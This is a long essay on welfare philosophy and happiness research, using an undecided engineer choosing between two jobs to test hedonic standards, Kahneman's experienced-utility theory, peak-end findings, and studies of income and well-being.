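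Later surveys suggest that people value reality partly for the company. Weijers asked 140 Americans online whether permanently moving into a machine that offered a much more enjoyable life would be the best thing for them, and 42% said yes. He gave 101 others the same story but added that their family and friends had all moved into machines of their own, and 68% said yes. Weijers (2019) says in *There's No Place Like Home* that people don't want to lose the experience of their existing relationships, whether or not this reluctance is a bias.

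Both of Maya's jobs are real, so an adviser who recommends the more enjoyable one isn't recommending a simulated life. The experience machine shows at most that enjoyment is not her whole good. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, tested a case closer to hers. They replaced the machine with a pill that would change how people felt without replacing the world they perceived, and the share who accepted the pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably objects that this makes it a different thought experiment, but job A, like the pill, offers a more pleasant life in the same world.

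Whether the objection weakens for someone without preferences depends on why reality matters. A preference theorist would say that the machine is bad for most people because they want their lives to be real. That reason would not apply to someone who didn't want this. A defender of an objective list would say that contact with reality is good for people whether they want it or not, and would object just as strongly in that person's case.

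The experience machine gives little reason to doubt happiness as evidence of a person's good. Outside the machine, people usually feel good at work because something real is going well, such as the work itself or their friendships with colleagues. The exception is when they are deceived. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who dies believing that his family and colleagues love and respect him, when they have been pretending for their own gain. If Maya's colleagues at the small practice privately despised her, her enjoyable weeks there would not be evidence of friendship.

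### What pleasure is

The argument's third premise is that facts about experience determine how the jobs rank. A cold swim, a good joke and a solved equation don't seem to share a feeling, which makes the premise harder to accept than it would be if pleasure were a single feeling that came in different amounts. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, looked for a quality common to all pleasures and found only that the person having them regards them as desirable.

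Philosophers have explained what makes experiences pleasant in two ways. Felt-quality theorists say that pleasant experiences share a feeling, though it may be a general tone that is hard to notice on its own. Attitude theorists say that an experience is pleasant because the person having it likes it, or wants it to continue, for the way it feels. On this view, a swim and a joke can both be pleasant without feeling at all alike.

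If attitude theorists are right, the hedonic and preference-based accounts are closer than they first appear, because liking an experience as it happens is much like having a preference. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi endorses Richard Brandt's argument that theories based on happiness are equivalent to one version of the theory that welfare consists in satisfying actual preferences. One might then worry that a person without preferences has no pleasures to measure.

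The worry is mostly unfounded. Maya can have no preference between two jobs on paper and still hate standing in the aisle of a train at seven in the morning. She dislikes what she is feeling at that moment, and she can do so without having compared the jobs.

The difficulty returns when the adviser compares pleasures of different kinds. Job B might give Maya long hours absorbed in a large project, while job A would give her more unhurried suppers with friends. Suppose she has just had a week of each and can't say which she enjoyed more. The adviser can repeat the small-improvement test by asking her to imagine the week of suppers with slightly better food. If she still can't say, she did not enjoy the weeks equally, and facts about her enjoyment may leave the jobs unranked, just as her preferences did.

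A felt-quality theorist can reply that one week contained more of the common feeling even though Maya can't tell which. That is possible, but it does little to help an adviser who has to rely on what Maya can tell. Attitude theorists can appeal to how strongly she liked each moment, but they then have to explain how to compare strengths of liking across such different experiences.

If anything, this objection is more likely to apply when preferences are missing, since the variety of satisfactions in the two jobs may be why Maya has no preference. The adviser can still use what she reports. A crowded journey and an uncrowded one differ in only one way, and almost anyone would enjoy the uncrowded one more. As for the other differences between the jobs, the adviser can tell her that job A would probably be less tiring and job B more absorbing, without claiming to know the total happiness either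 would bring.

Harsanyi adds that some pleasures exist only because of a prior desire. People enjoy their team's victory because they wanted the team to win, and someone who didn't care would get no such pleasure from the same match. If finishing a bridge would please Maya only because she had come to want to build it, the adviser can't predict that pleasure without predicting the desire. The discomfort of a long journey depends much less on what she wants. Her feelings therefore depend least on her preferences when they come from things like noise, fatigue and back pain, and most when they come from the achievements that draw people to ambitious jobs.

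Some hedonists have changed their account of pleasure to deal with the experience machine. In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), Fred Feldman described a version of hedonism on which pleasure counts for more when a person takes it in something true. Someone in the machine who believes she has written a novel takes pleasure in a book that doesn't exist, so her pleasure counts for less. This handles the machine well, but an adviser who adopted it could no longer rank two lives by how they felt alone, and would also have to find out which pleasures were taken in something true.

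### Contentment in deprivation

People can be content with very little. The economist Amartya Sen, in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), wrote of beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives who learn to take pleasure in small mercies because they could not otherwise carry on. If welfare is pleasure, their welfare may be quite high, but Sen thought this measure badly underestimates what they lack.

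A hedonist can reply that an adviser should compare how happy a person would be in each life open to them, and not approve of poor conditions just because the person is content. A labourer who enjoys small mercies would probably enjoy having land and enough to eat much more. The hedonist can also question whether the person is content, since somebody who has learned not to complain may report a pleasant life without having one. These replies cover many cases, but not that of a person who really is happy in poor conditions and would be no happier elsewhere. A strict hedonist has to say that this person gains nothing by leaving.

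Preferences also adapt to deprivation, as Sen recognised. Jon Elster named his book on the subject *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are not worth having. So adaptation gives an adviser no reason to trust people's preferences over their feelings. L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), proposed counting a person's happiness as welfare only when it is informed and autonomous, meaning that it doesn't rest on ignorance or on pressure to accept one's lot.

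Imagine a different Maya, who has spent ten years at a firm that never gives women its large projects. She stopped hoping for one long ago, and she is cheerful enough doing small repairs. She has no preference between the jobs because she has never seriously considered running a project. Her contentment with small jobs and her lack of preference have the same cause. The deprivation objection is stronger here than it would be if she still badly wanted a large project, because the adviser would then at least have had a warning.

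Deprivation, unlike the experience machine, also makes happiness less reliable as evidence. An adviser can tell little from this Maya's cheerfulness about whether she has the freedom or opportunities that others in her profession take for granted. The adviser should ask what she has had to get used to, and perhaps arrange for her to spend a few days on a large project before asking how she feels about one. (Most people get used to changes, which also makes feelings harder to predict, but that is a separate problem.) The actual Maya has worked on whatever she liked, so her adviser has less reason to worry about this.

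### Goods outside experience

Harsanyi's main objection to happiness theories is that people want things to be true of the world as well as of their own minds. They want to have real friends and to accomplish something, and they want other people to be happy. He adds that such theories can't allow for true altruism, since they imply that parents who sacrifice for their children do so for their own happiness.

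This last point is an objection to the theory of motivation, held by some hedonists, that people always act for their own pleasure. Harsanyi's parents are a good counterexample to that theory. But someone can hold that Maya's welfare consists in pleasure and still accept that she sends her father money entirely for his sake. On that view, the £300 a month makes his life better and may make hers slightly worse, which is how many people would describe a sacrifice.

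The father's need for money therefore doesn't refute the hedonic account of welfare. But he needs it just as much when Maya is undecided, so it matters just as much. The adviser can't use Maya's happiness as evidence of that need, because her mood at the end of a working week doesn't show whether her father can pay his heating bill. An adviser who says job A would be better for Maya should add that this judgment doesn't take her father's needs into account.

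Accomplishment is a harder case for the hedonist, because people think of it as good for the person who achieves it. If Maya wants to have built a bridge, a preference theorist can say that building one is good for her even if she hates every day on site. If she doesn't care about bridges, the preference theorist has no reason to count the bridge, which leaves less to weigh against her enjoyment. An objective list theorist might still count it. So the objection is weaker for a person with few wants, but only on theories that make her good depend on what she wants.

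Harsanyi mentions that Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather suffer than be unable to think clearly. Given how sure Freud was, a doctor would have struggled to justify drugging him for the sake of his welfare. Now suppose that another patient in the same pain has no view about whether a clear head is worth the suffering, and that nothing the doctor explains gives her one. Recommending the painkiller seems right, even to someone who thinks that clear thought is good in itself, because the pain is very bad and the patient has nothing in particular to do that requires a clear head.

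The second patient is the best case for letting happiness decide. The difference in how she would feel is enormous and hardly depends on her other desires, and she has not made the competing good her own. Maya's options differ less in how she would feel, and more counts against job A, so the same reasoning supports job A less strongly.

### Hausman's case against the new hedonists

The economists sometimes called new hedonists propose that welfare economics should aim to make people happy instead of satisfying their preferences. They go further than Maya's adviser needs to. In his 2010 essay, Hausman argues that economists should not make this change because the notion of happiness is too ambiguous and the objections to identifying it with welfare are too serious. Weijers lists the essay among more than two dozen works that treat the experience machine as decisive or imply that it is.

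Hausman also criticises the view, which he associates with Kahneman and several co-authors, that welfare is "objective happiness", the sum of a person's momentary pleasures. Someone could reject this view and still think that happiness in some broader sense matters most. Kahneman later doubted that momentary happiness was enough.

Hausman doesn't think that welfare consists in satisfying actual preferences either, partly because false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. In Harsanyi's example, a man with pneumonia asks for a drug that would do nothing for him, because he thinks it is the best one available. Getting that drug would satisfy his preference but leave him ill.

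False belief thus counts against both happiness and preference as standards. It can make a person enjoy a friendship that doesn't exist or want a useless drug. Hausman still favours preferences as a measure because he thinks they are good evidence of welfare when people judge their own interests well. That is plausible for someone whose preferences are clear.

This defence doesn't apply to Maya, however, because she has no preference from which an adviser could infer what is good for her. Hausman's reasons for treating preferences as a better measure of welfare than happiness therefore aren't relevant to her choice, though his reasons for denying that happiness is welfare still are. An adviser who agrees with him on both points can treat enjoyable weeks at job A as evidence that other things would go well for her there, such as her health, her friendships and the fit between the work and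 her abilities. These may be good for her whether or not she prefers the job that provides them, so the evidence doesn't depend on any preference about the jobs.

His complaint about ambiguity also applies, because the job Maya would enjoy more from hour to hour may not be the one that would leave her more satisfied with her life.

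## Adding up the pleasure and pain of each option

To find out which job Maya would enjoy more from hour to hour, her adviser has to combine thousands of passing feelings into one figure for each job. In their 1997 paper, Kahneman and colleagues give rules for doing this, using a record of how a person feels at each moment to determine when one whole record is better than another. The rules work only if the record is accurate, which is a lot to assume about anyone's reports of happiness.

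### The rules for a total

The record contains a rating of instant utility for each moment. Each rating has to include everything that affects how the person feels at that moment. If Maya is tired on Tuesday evening because of that morning's train, the evening's rating has to include her tiredness, along with any dread of Wednesday's train. An adviser who asked only whether she was enjoying her supper might miss both.

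The scale also needs a fixed zero for moments that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Kahneman and colleagues compare this zero to a neutral temperature. Someone who puts one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water will eventually say that both hands feel neither hot nor cold. The neutral feeling is the same even though the water temperatures differ. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, doubts that the zero is stable, because a woman who becomes rich enough to eat caviar may get less pleasure from tuna. But she may be correctly reporting that she enjoys tuna less than she used to. The zero would have moved only if she now called a different feeling neutral.

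Given such ratings, the theory has three main axioms:

1. Adding a stretch of neutral time to a record does not change its total.
2. Raising the rating of any moment never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one stretch of a record with a better stretch improves the whole record, whatever comes before or after.

The third axiom implies separability, which means that how much a stretch of feeling contributes does not depend on the feelings around it. With a technical assumption about continuity, the axioms imply that one record is better than another exactly when it has the larger value of

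U = ∫₀ᵀ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the rating at time t, T is the length of the record, and v is a function that rescales the ratings. A higher rating never gets a lower value from v, and a rating of zero stays zero. On a graph of the rescaled ratings, U is the area above the zero line minus the area below it.

The proof divides the record into short intervals of equal length. Separability allows the intervals' contributions to be added together. By the first axiom, neutral time makes no difference, so a burst of pleasure surrounded by neutral time is worth the same in the first interval as in the last. The same function v therefore applies to every interval, and the sum becomes an integral as the intervals shrink.

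The rescaling is necessary because people's ratings may show only which of two moments felt better, not by how much. Under a fourth axiom, raising the ratings in two records by the same amount for the same length of time doesn't change which record is better. If this holds, equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in feeling, so the ratings don't need rescaling and total utility is their integral over time.

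The theory is also time-neutral. An hour at +3 counts the same whether it comes first or last, this year or in ten years, so only the time spent at each level matters. Economists usually allow people to discount the future, because someone making a decision today gives more weight to what happens soon. Kahneman and colleagues reply that total utility is not a judgement made from any particular date. They add that discounting favours self-destructive habits, which bring pleasure now and harm later.

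### Maya's two days

Suppose that Maya rates her hours from −10 to +10, that equal steps on her scale represent equal differences in feeling, and that she is awake for 16 hours a day. With some invented ratings, her working days look like this:

| Part of the day | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling | 0.5 h × −1 = −0.5 | 2.33 h × −1 = −2.33 |
| Working | 8 h × 2 = 16 | 8 h × 3 = 24 |
| Other waking time | 7.5 h × 4 = 30 | 5.67 h × 4 = 22.67 |
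| Total | 45.5 | 44.3 |

Job A scores about 1.2 points a day higher than job B, even though Maya would enjoy the work in job B more. Job B's longer journey lowers its score mainly by using up free time. The extra 110 minutes on the train are worth −1.8 points, and they replace time at home worth 7.3 points.

A small change in Maya's ratings could erase this lead. The jobs would be equal if she rated her work in job B at about 3.15 instead of 3, and probably no one could predict a year's average feeling that precisely. They would also be equal if she rated travelling at about −0.4 in both. If she came to enjoy reading on the train enough to rate travelling at zero, job B would be ahead.

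Money counts in this calculation only through how it makes Maya feel. The table rates her free time the same in both jobs, as if the extra £6,000 a year from job B gave her no pleasure. Job A leads by about 257 points over 220 working days. Job B would leave her about 3,570 waking hours a year outside work and travel, including weekends and holidays. If the extra money made those hours better by an average of about 0.07 of a point, job A's lead would disappear.

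The result also depends on the scale. Suppose the step from +2 to +3 is really worth 1.5 and the step from +3 to +4 only 0.5. Job A's total stays at 45.5, but job B's rises to 48.3. The adviser can test the scale by asking Maya whether an hour at +2 followed by an hour at +4 would be as good as two hours at +3. If she says yes, the scale is probably about right over that range.

Where zero falls on the scale matters less here because both days contain 16 waking hours. Adding one point to every rating would add 16 points to both totals. But if Maya had to get up half an hour earlier for the train, that day would have more waking time, and the adviser would need to know whether the extra half-hour was better than neutral.

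On these figures, the adviser should tell Maya that enjoyment alone doesn't clearly favor either job. The calculation still shows that she should find out more about her working hours and think about what she would do with the money, and worry less about how unpleasant the train itself is.

### Football, beer and the order of feelings

The theory's critics mostly object to separability and time neutrality. Mitrouchev imagines John, who plays football and then has a beer. John rates the football at 6 and the beer at 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks the beer first, he rates it at 5 and football on a full stomach at −3, for a total of 2. Because the order changes the total, Mitrouchev suggests that separability should apply only to episodes far enough apart in time not to affect each other.

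The example of John shows that the order of events matters, which Kahneman and colleagues accept. They say that whether someone would rather walk or read in the afternoon depends on whether they spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer. Separability concerns the order of feelings, so John's total would be 13 whether he felt 6 and then 7 or 7 and then 6. In the example, changing the order of events changes the ratings, so the theory correctly gives the two afternoons different totals.

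But the objection does point to a practical mistake that advisers could easily make. Maya's table lists her free time at +4 in both jobs, as if an evening would feel the same after a 70-minute journey as after a 15-minute one. If the longer journey tired her enough to lower that rating to +3.5, job B would lose another 2.8 points a day. The adviser therefore has to take the rest of the day into account when rating each hour.

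Mitrouchev argues against time neutrality with the example of a man who feels −2 when he gets up for work and +7 when he plays with his cat in the evening, and who thinks the evening should count for more. If he thinks so because the evening feels better, the rating of 7 already reflects that, and giving the evening extra weight would count its pleasure twice. If he thinks an equally pleasant hour is worth more just because it comes in the evening, it is fair to ask him why. Derek Parfit made this point with the example of a man who does not care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, and so would choose agony on Tuesday over much milder pain on Wednesday.

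Mitrouchev asks in reply whether people always need a reason for such preferences. Perhaps they don't, and an adviser who wants to satisfy the man's preferences might give his evenings extra weight. But that gives a hedonist no reason to do so, because the extra weight doesn't correspond to any extra pleasure. Time neutrality would matter to Maya mainly if one job started badly and improved. Several good years in job B could outweigh a miserable first one, however distant they seemed to her now.

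### Where an episode ends

Read could think of no episode that is independent of the rest of a person's life, and gives the example of a party. The guest's mood rises when the invitation arrives, she enjoys the evening, and she remembers it fondly once her hangover has gone. To capture the party's full effect on her, we have to measure over a longer period, but some effects may always fall outside that period unless it covers her whole life. Read provisionally concludes that there may be very few cases, or none, in which we can use experienced utility to tell which option is better.

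This seems too pessimistic when the task is to compare two options. Maya's adviser needs to estimate how her life would go with each job, not how much of each hour's pleasure is due to her job. The adviser can ignore any period that would feel the same either way. For example, if Maya would be equally happy with either job after ten years, only the first ten years matter to the comparison.

Read is right, though, that a single working day is too short. Over five years, job A's lead of 257 points a year would amount to about 1,280 points. But experience of large projects in job B might later get Maya a post in which every working hour felt half a point better than it otherwise would have. That would add 880 points a year and make up the difference in about eighteen months. The adviser can't predict her career that well, but should at least ask where each job tends to lead.

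Read also asks whether a single scale captures everything a person feels. A hospital patient who rates her pain may also feel fear, hope or curiosity. Similarly, if the adviser asks Maya how the train was, she may rate the train and leave out her pleasure at the thought of seeing a friend that evening. To calculate a total, the adviser has to ask how she feels overall.

### What people remember of an episode

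When people look back on an experience, they don't seem to add it up this way. Suppose someone rates their pain from 0 to 10 every five minutes. The ratings are 2, 5 and 8 in one episode, and 2, 5, 8, 4 and 2 in another. They add up to 15 in the first episode and 21 in the second, which contains all the pain of the first plus ten more minutes of it.

According to the peak-end rule, people's memory of how bad an episode was depends on the average of its worst and last moments. The shorter episode averages 8, since its last moment was also its worst, and the longer one averages 5, so the person would remember the longer episode as milder. This is also an example of duration neglect, in which an episode's length has little or no effect of its own on how people remember it.

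*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier test with a very similar pair. People saw a series of a stranger's discomfort ratings, for example during exposure to a loud drill, and judged how unpleasant the whole experience was. They judged 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The worst and last ratings explained 94% of the variation in their judgements of such series, and adding duration explained only another 3%.

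Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) then tested feelings that people had experienced themselves. They showed volunteers 16 short films without plots, some pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and others unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and another of about two minutes. While watching, the volunteers moved a knob to show how they felt, and afterwards they rated each film as a whole. The peak-end average correlated at 0.77 with the overall ratings of the pleasant films and at 0.69 with those of the unpleasant ones. Once the researchers controlled for this average, duration had almost no correlation with either set of ratings.

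Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern among patients having a colonoscopy in a Toronto hospital. The patients rated their discomfort every minute and later rated the total pain. Kahneman and colleagues report that these later ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average, but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes. When the researchers asked the doctors whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic, their answers were also almost unrelated to how long the procedure had taken.

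These correlations don't show that a better ending causes a better memory, so Redelmeier and Kahneman ran a randomised trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, the doctor left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination. This was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than the minutes before. Nobody told the patients that the extra minute was part of an experiment. Kahneman and colleagues report that patients who had the longer procedure rated it significantly better overall.

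### Choosing the longer pain

In the cold-water experiment, Kahneman and colleagues tested whether such memories affect what people choose. Each of 32 male students put one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, he did the same with his other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 seconds more while the temperature rose by about a degree. The water was still painful, though less so for most of the students. Half of the students did the longer trial first. The researchers then told the students that they would have to repeat one of the trials and asked which they preferred.

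Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the longer trial. Of the 21 who had reported a clear fall in discomfort at the end, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the other 11. Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but on average the group said that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall. That cannot be right if it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

When researchers repeated the experiment without asking people to report their pain as they felt it, 24 of 37 still chose the longer trial. People often make the same choice with unpleasant noises, preferring ten loud seconds followed by four quieter ones to the ten loud seconds alone.

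However, Kahneman and colleagues say that when people see hypothetical records of a long and a short trial side by side, they almost always choose the short one. The preference for the longer trial therefore seems to depend on how people compare the two. An adviser should be careful about treating it as a considered view that memories matter more than pain.

Later research supports the peak-end rule in general, though not in every detail. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, found a large and robust peak-end effect, stronger than the effects of duration or of how an episode began. But in *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, a randomised trial from 2020, 47 people finished an exercise test with two easier minutes. Their worst breathlessness explained 43% of the variation in the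 breathlessness they recalled, and adding their final breathlessness to the analysis didn't improve on this.

*Mental effort and discomfort*, a 2018 study of people doing a demanding mental task, found that peak, final and average discomfort all helped to predict how much discomfort people remembered, but total discomfort did not. The exact formula for predicting such memories is therefore uncertain, but the evidence that people neglect duration is fairly strong.

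The early experiments used short episodes that were entirely pleasant or entirely unpleasant, and participants only watched or endured them. A job is long, mixed and active, so we can't safely predict Maya's memory of one from its best hour and its last. But duration neglect could still mislead her if she tried the 70-minute journey for a week. She might remember one awful morning and a pleasant ride home on Friday, and give too little weight to the nearly twelve hours she spent on trains. The adviser can reduce this problem by asking separately how long she travelled and how she felt on average, as Kahneman and colleagues recommend.

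### Serving the experience or the memory

Oliver (2017), in *Distinguishing between experienced utility and remembered utility*, traces the renewed interest in maximising experienced utility as an ethical rule to research of this kind from the 1990s. If people's memories lead them to choose more pain, it seems natural to judge their options by the pain itself. Kahneman and colleagues took this view in 1993 and called the choice of the longer cold-water trial a mistake.

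Mitrouchev thinks that remembered utility may matter more, because a memory can last for years after the experience ends, and a patient's memory of a procedure is what matters to him afterwards. Kahneman and Sugden had considered a similar view, that life is the accumulation of a stock of good and bad memories. On that view, a holiday that was tedious for most of a fortnight could be a great success if it included three wonderful days.

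The hedonic account can explain much of why memories matter. Fondly remembering a holiday is itself pleasant, and the theory counts that pleasure along with everything else the person feels. Calling an episode good because someone rates it highly afterwards is a different claim. A standard based only on such ratings would imply that the two toasters were equally good for the man with amnesia, which seems a decisive objection to it.

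A longer painful procedure can sometimes improve a patient's total experience. Suppose an extra minute of pain during a colonoscopy left her with a milder memory of it, which made her more willing to return for another. If the second examination led to treatment that spared her months of illness, a doctor could defend the extra minute by pointing to her total experience over several years. But this wouldn't justify adding the minute without telling her, and it depends on whether patients who remember the procedure as less painful are in fact more likely to return.

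By 2018 Kahneman had changed his mind about what people want. In a Haaretz interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he said that "people don't want to be happy the way I've defined the term". He thought they cared much more about being satisfied with the story they tell about their lives. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (November 2018), he gave this as one reason he left happiness research. He said that memories matter so much because they are "the only thing we get to keep".

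This doesn't show that the students who chose the longer cold-water trial were right. Life satisfaction is a judgement of one's whole life, whereas remembered utility is a judgement of one past episode. Someone might care deeply about having raised a family or built a bridge and still see no point in 30 more seconds of cold water. Kahneman's statement gives an adviser a reason to consider Maya's satisfaction with her life, but it's a poor reason to trust her memory of how painful a week on the train was.

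His claim is also about what people want, so it supports satisfaction as a standard most directly on a preference-based account of welfare. A hedonist can accept that most people want satisfaction more than pleasant hours and still think that their welfare consists of pleasant hours. Maya's adviser turned to happiness because she had no preference between the jobs, so it would be odd to switch to satisfaction merely because other people prefer it. The adviser should ask what Maya herself wants. If she cares more about looking back on large projects than about pleasant evenings, she does have a preference, and it favours job B.

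Mitrouchev suggests that the importance of memory may lead economists to return to people's choices as the standard of welfare. People tend to choose what they remember favourably, so if memories are what matter, their choices may be good evidence of welfare. That doesn't help with Maya, who has made no choice and has no memories of either job. The economist Douglas Bernheim raises an objection that is harder to answer, which is that there may be no total happiness in a person's mind before someone asks for it.

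People probably differ in how much they value their memories. In the empirical study *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) found extensive individual differences in people's preferences about pleasure and pain and in how willing they were to trade them off. Kahneman said on the podcast *Conversations with Tyler* that he almost never went back to photographs and had little empathy for people who wanted to relive a holiday. A good memory adds few pleasant hours for someone like him, but may give a lot of pleasure to someone who spends every Sunday with her photo albums.

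The adviser can therefore ask Maya how often she thinks about past work, and whether doing so makes her happy. Pride in a large project might improve her mood on the train or at supper, and the invented ratings don't yet include this. If it raised her mood by one point for 70 minutes of each working day, job B's total would equal job A's.

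## Measuring experience and predicting it for one person

Maya's two totals use invented ratings. To replace them, her adviser has to measure how people feel during days like those in each job, and then predict how Maya would feel. Both steps introduce errors, which could be larger than job A's lead of 1.2 points a day.

### Asking people how they feel

The most direct method is experience sampling. A phone buzzes at unpredictable times, and the person rates how she feels right then. Researchers in earlier studies asked for four to nine ratings a day over several days, according to *The Role of Affect Spin*. Because people rate the present moment, they rely little on memory. But the prompts are a nuisance, some people drop out, and short events are easy to miss. With six random prompts in a 16-hour waking day, Maya would get one during job A's half-hour of travel about once every five days.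 People also ignore their phones in meetings and while driving, so those moments go unrecorded more often than others.

The day reconstruction method needs only one session. *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004) introduced it through the Texas study, with reports from 909 working women. According to *As cold as a fish?*, the person first divides the previous day into episodes, such as eating breakfast or travelling to work, and describes them in a private diary. This step is meant to stop her from thinking only of the memorable parts. She then notes when each episode began and ended and rates her feelings during it. Her net affect is the positive ratings minus the negative ones, with each episode weighted by its length.

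Kahneman and Krueger (2006), in *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being*, report the Texas women's average net affect for each activity. It was about 2.0 for the morning commute, 2.8 for the evening commute, 2.7 for work and 3.9 for relaxing. An hour of commuting was therefore about 1.5 points worse than an hour of relaxing. At that rate, job B's extra 110 minutes of travel would lower Maya's daily total by about 2.75 points, and job B would make up the loss if its work felt a third of a point better than job A's. These points come from a 0-to-6 scale, so they don't convert directly to the points in her table.

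Day reconstruction still depends on memory, though only of the day before. In *Real-time Symptom Assessment in Patients With Endometriosis*, 19 patients rated their abdominal pain repeatedly during the day and then once for the day as a whole. The momentary ratings averaged 3.29, but the end-of-day rating averaged 4.31, closer to the average daily maximum of 4.80. Day reconstruction should reduce this error because it asks about one episode at a time. But *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method and the Experience Sampling Method* reports that when both methods were used to assess the same moments, their agreement varied considerably with the kind of analysis.

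A life-satisfaction question takes only a few seconds to answer, so surveys can put it to hundreds of thousands of people, but the answer may depend on what the person happens to be thinking about. In 1988, Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked students how happy they were with their lives and how often they went on dates. The answers had almost no correlation when the happiness question came first, but a correlation of 0.66 when the dating question came first. Schimmack and Oishi (2005) pooled many such experiments and found that question order usually matters much less than this.

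Neither net affect for a single day nor reported life satisfaction is very stable. Krueger and Schkade (2008), in *The reliability of subjective well-being measures*, interviewed 229 women on two Thursdays two weeks apart. The correlation between the two interviews was 0.64 for net affect and 0.59 for life satisfaction. By a standard formula, averaging about five similar days would raise the correlation for net affect to 0.9. Maya's adviser should therefore ask her, and any engineers she wants to learn from, to reconstruct several ordinary days.

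### What the extra money would do

Research on income shows that the choice of measure can matter a lot. In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' emotional well-being rose with household income up to about $75,000 a year and then stopped rising. They used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey, which asked yes-or-no questions such as whether people had felt a lot of worry the day before. But Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000*, found no such plateau. He had collected about 1.7 million phone ratings from 33,391 employed American adults, who answered "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale. Average happiness rose steadily with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain.

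The two sides then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reanalysed the phone ratings, looking separately at happier and less happy people within each income group. Among the least happy 15 to 20%, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. In the middle of the happiness range it kept rising, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

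Kahneman and Deaton had missed the continued rise because their questions made high positive scores too easy to get. People with high incomes averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feelings, which left little room for higher scores. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a memory test that nearly all healthy people pass, which can measure how severe someone's dementia is but can't distinguish a good memory from an excellent one. The Gallup questions similarly measured degrees of unhappiness.

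Suppose an American surgeon asks whether to move from a post paying $120,000 to one paying $180,000. An adviser who relied on the 2010 result would tell her to expect no improvement in how she feels. In the 2023 estimates, that increase in income is associated with a gain of about half a point on a 100-point scale for someone at the 30th percentile of happiness, and about a seventh of a point, too little to distinguish from zero, for someone at the 15th. An adviser who cared about life satisfaction would probably give more weight to the higher salary, because Kahneman and Deaton found that people's evaluations of their lives kept improving as income rose above $75,000.

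Other studies have found even weaker links between money and daily feelings. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* describes research that found no relationship between income and daily happiness in American time-use data, and a replication in German data. Among 3,364 German employees, Schöllgen, Kersten and Rose (2019), in *Income Trajectories and Subjective Well-Being*, found that income was more strongly and consistently associated with life satisfaction than with the balance of good and bad feelings. Researchers have also continued to argue about a plateau. Bennedsen (2024) reanalysed Killingsworth's data and reported a plateau at about $200,000, whereas Killingsworth (2024) found that very wealthy people were considerably more satisfied with their lives than people with merely high incomes.

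Maya would earn far less than that in either job, and both sides of the original dispute agree that feelings improve with income at her level of pay. The improvement is small, though. In the phone ratings, the median happiness of people with household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 differed by about five points out of 100. If happiness rises with the logarithm of income, the difference between £38,000 and £44,000 corresponds to about a quarter of a point out of 100, or 0.05 of a point on Maya's scale from −10 to +10.

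She would never notice a change of that size, but it could still affect which job is ahead. Over a year of free time in job B, it would make up nearly three-quarters of job A's lead. If the money also made her hours at work and on the train that much better, job B would be slightly ahead.

However, these figures compare richer people with poorer ones, who also differ in health, family and much else. A randomised trial gives better evidence of the effect of money itself. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 Americans with low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 others who received $50 a month. The larger payments reduced stress and mental distress in the first year, but the benefit had gone by the second. Maya isn't poor, and £500 a month before tax is less money, so her adviser shouldn't expect the higher salary to improve her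 mood much after the first year.

### Whether ratings can be added at all

This arithmetic treats ratings as amounts. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019) object that ratings are only ordinal. If one person says "very happy" and another says "pretty happy", we may learn who is happier but not by how much, so comparisons of average happiness depend on an assumption about the distances between answers.

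Suppose ten engineers in jobs like job A all rate their days at 6 out of 10. Of ten engineers in jobs like job B, six rate their days at 4 and four rate them at 7. The averages are 6 and 5.2, so job A looks better. But the step from 6 to 7 may be as large as five of the steps below it. A rating of 7 would then count as 11, and the same answers would give job B an average of 6.8, higher than job A's 6.

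Bond and Lang show that such reversals are nearly always possible. Suppose that happiness in each group follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that we rescale every level of happiness x to eᶜˣ, where c is some positive number. This keeps all the levels in the same order. The group's new average is

exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

As c grows, the second term eventually outweighs the first, so the group with the wider spread ends up with the higher average, however low its original mean. A mirror-image rescaling favours the group with the narrower spread. Bond and Lang used such rescalings to reverse well-known findings, including some about income and marriage. A ranking holds under every rescaling only if one group does at least as well as the other at every level of the scale, which rarely happens.

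One reply, recommended by Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2022), is to compare medians. Rescaling the answers without changing their order doesn't change who is in the middle of a group, so the engineers' median remains higher for job A, as it is on the original scale (6 against 4). But a median doesn't reflect how much the happiest engineers enjoy their work, which matters to an adviser trying to predict a total.

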